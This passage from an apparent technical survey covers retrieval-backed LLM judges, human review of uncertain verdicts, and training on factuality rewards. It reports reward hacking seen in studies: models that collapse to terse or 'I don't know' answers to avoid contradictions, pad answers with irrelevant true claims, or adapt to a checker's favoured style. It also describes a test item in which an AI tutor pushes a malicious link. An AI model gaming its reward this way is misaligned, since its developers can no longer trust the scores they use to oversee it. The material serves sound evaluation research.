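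Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual accuracy on the 122 items to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. When the AI's main answer was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain that could be due to chance.

The researchers call this over-reliance, and people did adopt an AI suggestion in 61% of responses when the AI's main answer was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those items than people working alone, so there is little sign that the suggestions caused extra errors. People working alone were only 19.3% accurate, however, which left little room for accuracy to fall. It is clearer that the suggestions rarely helped people correct the AI.

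A second form of help split each item into smaller questions and asked people only the ones the AI was unsure about. This worked for questions that need several separate facts. On 20 web-research items, the majority's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. It failed on all 17 deception items. In one, an AI tutor tries to get the user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI turned the transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

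Routing by the kind of question might work better than routing by confidence. In one deception set, people caught assistants that fished for personal information, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In the web-research set, all 12 items that only people got right were simple questions answerable with one search. Both patterns come from few cases, and the researchers noticed them only afterwards.

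### Choosing the limit and planning the work

A lower limit makes the accepted verdicts more reliable, but it also sends more cases to people. If *c* is coverage, *e* is the error rate among accepted verdicts and *h* is the error rate of the people who take the rest, then

overall error rate = *c·e* + (1 − *c*)·*h*

Applying this to 10,000 verdicts, with the uncorrected NQ-Open figures for Qwen3-8B, gives:

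| Limit | Cases for people | Hours of work | Overall error if people are wrong 30% of the time | Overall error if people are wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 90 | 20% | 17% |
| 15% | 7,600 | 380 | 26% | 11% |

The hours assume one person per case and three minutes each, roughly the pace of the participants in Xu and colleagues' study. A majority vote of three would triple them. If people are wrong 30% of the time, tightening the limit from 20% to 15% makes the system as a whole worse. A developer should therefore measure people's accuracy on the cases the judge declines before choosing a limit. (People may do better at the stricter limit, since some of the extra cases are easier.)

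Several hundred labelled cases seem a sensible minimum for the calibration set at a 20% limit. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's coverage was 55% with 200 calibration cases, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. Lower limits require many more cases. The calibration set should be a random sample of the cases the judge will evaluate, and people should check the labels because label errors carry over into the thresholds.

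A better uncertainty score can help more than a larger calibration set. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdict was correct. At a 10% limit, the add-on raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%.

The developer needs to recalibrate after any change to the judge, its instructions, the search engine or the model under test. Between changes, people can check a random sample of accepted verdicts, perhaps 200 a month. If the developer treats 50 or more errors in that sample as a warning, a true error rate of exactly 20% would trigger it only about one month in 20, while a rate of 30% would trigger it about 95% of the time. The cases that people already handle cannot serve as this sample, because they are the ones the judge declined.

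People who are handed a case should also receive the retrieved passages. Pavlíček and colleagues found that judges sometimes abstain even when they have all the evidence they need. In those cases, a person may only need to read the passages to reach a verdict.

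## Scoring outputs in bulk: training rewards and release tests

People can take over doubtful cases when a judge reviews a few thousand answers, but not when it scores hundreds of thousands during training. The judge must then turn every verdict into a number, even when it has little evidence. The kind of number it uses determines which mistakes reduce the model's reward, and so what the model learns.

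### Four scores for one answer

Suppose a user asks who sang the *Half & Half* theme and when and where the show ran. A model replies, "It ran on UPN from 2002 to 2006, and Erica Campbell sang the theme." The reply makes four claims, about the network, the first year, the last year and the singer, and only the claim about the singer is false.

| Type of score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
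| Share of supported claims | Three of four claims have support | 0.75 |
| Pass or fail | One false claim fails the whole answer | 0 |
| Preference | A rival answer gives the same dates and network but names Melonie Daniels | Loses |
| Marking scheme | 0 of 1 point for the singer, 0.5 of 0.5 for the network, 0.5 of 0.5 for the dates | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The marking scheme follows *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The score is the sum of *w·v* divided by the sum of *w*, where *w* is the weight of each required fact and *v* is 1 if the answer states the fact fully, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't state it at all. Vital facts have a weight of 1 and merely useful ones 0.5.

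These scores reward different changes to the answer. If the model deletes the false claim about Campbell, the answer's share of supported claims rises to 1 and the answer passes, but it still gets 0.5 under the marking scheme. If the model keeps the false claim and adds ten true facts about UPN, the share rises to 0.93 (13/14), but the answer still fails. If the answer names Daniels but invents her birthplace, it fails but gets full marks under the marking scheme, which doesn't penalize additional false claims. A preference depends on the other answer in the comparison, so an answer with a false claim can still win against a worse one.

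### A reward model that searches

A reward model is a judge whose scores or choices developers use to train other models. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one to search before choosing between two long answers. It is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature.

To avoid paying for human labels, Hu and colleagues had a language model write questions from documents and answer each question twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. This gave them about 27,000 training pairs.

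The researchers trained the reward model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model received one point for a correct choice, plus half a point if it also used the right search tool, and nothing for a wrong choice. When the researchers removed the bonus, the model mostly stopped searching and guessed. When they gave the bonus for wrong choices too, it searched excessively.

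| Judge | Average accuracy on three new test sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 54% |
| GPT-4o with search | 63% |
| RM-R1, a 7B reward model without search | 54% |
| RM-R1 after further training on the same 27,000 pairs | 68% |
| OpenReward, 7B | 91% |

The last two rows suggest that search added a good deal beyond the training data. But Hu and colleagues built the test sets the same way as the training pairs, so a judge could do well by recognising which answer came from a document, whether or not the other answer was wrong. On two public tests built differently, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a 7B judge that had no search but about 15 times as much training data.

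Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose the better and worse answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. This raised a 7B model's average accuracy on three question sets from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when they used RM-R1 instead. OpenReward's choices did not improve accuracy on TriviaQA, one of the three sets.

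### Adding tools to an existing judge

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing judges without training them. In their system, a model first decides which of three tools would help it judge the answers: a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code runner, and a version of the code runner for arithmetic. It then reads the results and picks an answer. If no tool seems useful, the ordinary judge decides.

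For the factual test, the researchers took 100 pairs of long answers and planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. With a short prompt, GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with the tools. With a more detailed prompt, which told it to write its own answer before comparing the two, it scored 78% without the tools and 80% with them. The detailed prompt alone produced most of the gain, so a developer should try one before paying for searches.

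The tools helped most with difficult programming problems, where GPT-4o's score with the detailed prompt rose from 38% to 72%. Without tools, all the judges tended to prefer incorrect programs written by GPT-4 to correct ones from the dataset.

On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with tools. On another mathematics set, however, tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 88% to about 93%. On simple programming tasks, where the GPT-4 judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Giving GPT-4o the tools without the surrounding steps did not clearly help, and it made many of the replies unusable. Newer models may need less help with tools.

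Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases outside the tools' intended subjects in which the system used a tool and chose the wrong reply. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to give accurate help with dangerous requests.

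### Marking schemes built by search

Ma and colleagues use search to write the marking scheme. A model looks for passages that answer the question, rewrites the question using what it finds, and repeats this until its searches return nothing new. It then extracts short factual statements from the passages, merges duplicates and marks each statement as vital or useful.

To apply the schemes cheaply, Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the labels of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training raised its average macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a Qwen model nearly 60 times its size. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, not how often the small model is right.

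For short answers, the researchers got the best results by combining methods. On HotpotQA, exact text matching scored 0.82 and the small model scored 0.77. When the small model rechecked only the answers that exact matching had rejected, the score rose to 0.94. The same model before training reached 0.93 when used this way, so most of the gain came from adding a second check rather than from the training.

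Ma and colleagues describe their marking schemes as resistant to reward hacking, but have not yet used them to train a model. The schemes do not penalise extra false claims, so a model might learn to write very long answers to raise its chances of including every required fact.

### When the judge scores faithfulness

Some judges check whether an answer is faithful to the passages the model received, but not whether those passages are true. Suppose a question asks for the name of a singer, and the correct answer is Daniels. If a passage wrongly names Campbell, the faithful answer is "Campbell". If no passage names the singer, the model should answer that the passages don't give the name, even if the model learned it in training.

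In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models for this task on 4,000 pairs of answers. Their best model chose the better answer in 75.2% of test cases, compared with 59.7% for the best general-purpose model of the same type. The gap was widest when the passages did not contain the answer and the right choice was a refusal, with the two models scoring 81.6% and 23.2% respectively. When they trained the same model without the passages, its overall accuracy fell to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

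A developer whose system answers questions from a company's own documents may want this kind of judge. But a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of factual accuracy if the documents are wrong.

### What happens when a model trains on these scores

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different scores, using real user requests that called for factual answers. For the pass-or-fail score, a program retrieved eight passages for each answer, and a larger Qwen model checked whether any of them contradicted it. The answer scored 0 if any did and 1 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers trained one copy on VeriScore's share of supported claims and another on a language model's rating of overall quality, made without retrieval.

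| Score used in training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate on open-ended requests | Average on ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

Both retrieval-based scores greatly reduced errors, but training on the share of supported claims made the model much worse at open-ended requests. Training on the quality rating slightly increased unsupported claims in long answers.

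With the pass-or-fail score, the model wrote shorter biographies, averaging 13.6 claims instead of 30. The number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything it dropped was unsupported.

The model also learned to answer "I don't know", which earns full reward because it contradicts nothing. On PopQA, it declined to answer 55% of questions when allowed to. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On the graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. The percentages of correct answers are calculated from the paper's other figures. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

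Training did not harm mathematics and coding scores. But Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, so these tests helped decide which version of the model they reported. When the reward was the share of supported claims, they also stopped training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to other abilities.

The factual results are more convincing because the researchers tested long answers with different models and a stricter standard than in training. Training penalized a claim only if a passage contradicted it, whereas the test required a passage to support it. The improvement therefore probably reflects more than the model learning the quirks of its training judge.

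### Why training magnifies a judge's faults

In a test, a bad source spoils one verdict. In training, it can change what the model says. GRPO adjusts the model according to each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the only retrieved page wrongly names Campbell, and the model answers Daniels in six of eight attempts and Campbell in the other two. The Campbell answers score 1 and the Daniels answers score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The Campbell answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the Daniels answers −0.58, so training makes "Campbell" more likely. If the question recurs, the model may eventually give the wrong answer nearly every time, while the judge's scores rise.

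Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. When eight answers all score between 0.74 and 0.76, the best one gets about as large an advantage as it would if the scores were spread in the same pattern from 0.5 to 1. A judge's slight preference for a style can then have a large effect. Pass-or-fail scores avoid these tiny differences, but they provide no training signal when all eight answers pass or all fail.

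How the judge treats missing evidence also affects what the model learns. If the judge requires support, a true but obscure fact counts against the answer whenever the search misses the right page. This rewards the model for choosing facts that are easy to find. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore wrote more general, superficial answers. They also found that VeriScore can reward true but irrelevant statements, the problem Amatya and colleagues measured in other training methods.

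If the judge only looks for contradictions, the model is less likely to be penalized for false claims about obscure subjects. Chen and colleagues' judge would pass the answer "Erica Campbell" if the retrieved passages did not mention who sang the theme.

### Countermeasures

The most common countermeasure is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises

average score − β × divergence

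where the divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities for its own answers differ from the original model's. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model found that it could avoid contradictions by writing very short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without the same collapse, so developers probably have to tune the penalty for each model.

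Scoring the whole answer as pass or fail also helped. Chen and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- They passed any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5. The score remained sensitive to style, and the quality of answers fell.
- They scored the share of claims that no passage contradicted. The model added true statements that were less relevant to the request.
- They asked the same checker for a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned which styles the checker preferred.

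Rewarding a step only when the final result is correct can prevent a different kind of gaming, as Hu and colleagues found with their search bonus. Developers can also track qualities that the training score ignores. For example, the damage from training on VeriScore was visible in the responses to open-ended requests, but would not have been visible from the falling error rates alone.

None of these measures corrects the judge when it relies on a false page. A penalty for divergence may slow the model's shift towards "Campbell", but training still rewards that answer. To catch the mistake, developers need questions whose answers people have checked separately, like the correct answers that Kenton and colleagues held back in their mathematics experiment. The studies of retrieval-based rewards described here did not plant false pages during training, so they do not show how quickly a model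 would learn such an error.

### Cost, stored evidence and repeatability

A typical run in Chen and colleagues' study scored eight answers to each of 16 requests at each of 2,000 steps, or 256,000 answers. If each answer contained 30 claims, SAFE would need about 38 million searches to check them and cost about $46,000 at the prices Xie and colleagues gave.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by collecting up to ten web pages for each request before training. They also checked each answer in a single model call without splitting it into claims, which made scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

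Stored pages also make scores easier to repeat. But the researchers found the pages by searching with an existing answer to each request, so the pages mostly cover the claims in that answer. If the model later makes a different false claim, the stored pages may contain nothing that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pages may miss relevant information. During training, a developer could check a sample of answers with fresh searches and add the new pages to the stored set if they change the verdicts.

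Stored evidence also goes out of date. OpenReward, for example, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Ma and colleagues' marking schemes take one to two hours per question to build, but developers can reuse each scheme for every answer until the facts change.

Pavlíček and colleagues' judge changed its verdict on identical evidence, and storing pages does not prevent this. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of such random changes, but not the effect of the judge's consistent mistakes.

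### Reading the scores in release tests

Developers usually publish a new model's test results in a system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a router that chooses which of several models answers each request. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals including users' preferences and "measured correctness". Correctness scores can therefore affect which model a user gets even after release.

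Chen and colleagues follow this card in reporting a "hallucination rate", which for long answers they calculate as the share of claims that are incorrect. Such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the grader itself is wrong. If *t* is the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *a* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

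reported rate = *s·t* + *a*(1 − *t*)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims (*s* = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of true ones (*a* = 0.1). If 5% of an old model's claims are false, the grader flags 13.5% of its claims. If a new model halves the false-claim rate to 2.5%, the grader flags 11.75%, which is only 13% lower. A developer who knows *s* and *a* can recover the true rate of false claims with (flagged rate − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

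Comparing the grader with people does not fully solve the problem, because people miss errors too. The three annotators in Findeis and colleagues' study called 18% of the factual pairs a tie, and when they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors only about 77% of the time. A grader that disagreed with them could well be right. Planted errors give a better estimate of *s* if they resemble the model's real mistakes, and claims that experts carefully verified can be used to estimate *a*.

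Developers should measure these rates separately for each model they compare. If a new model mentions more obscure facts, the grader's searches will fail more often and *a* will rise. The new model could then appear less accurate than the old one even if it makes fewer mistakes.
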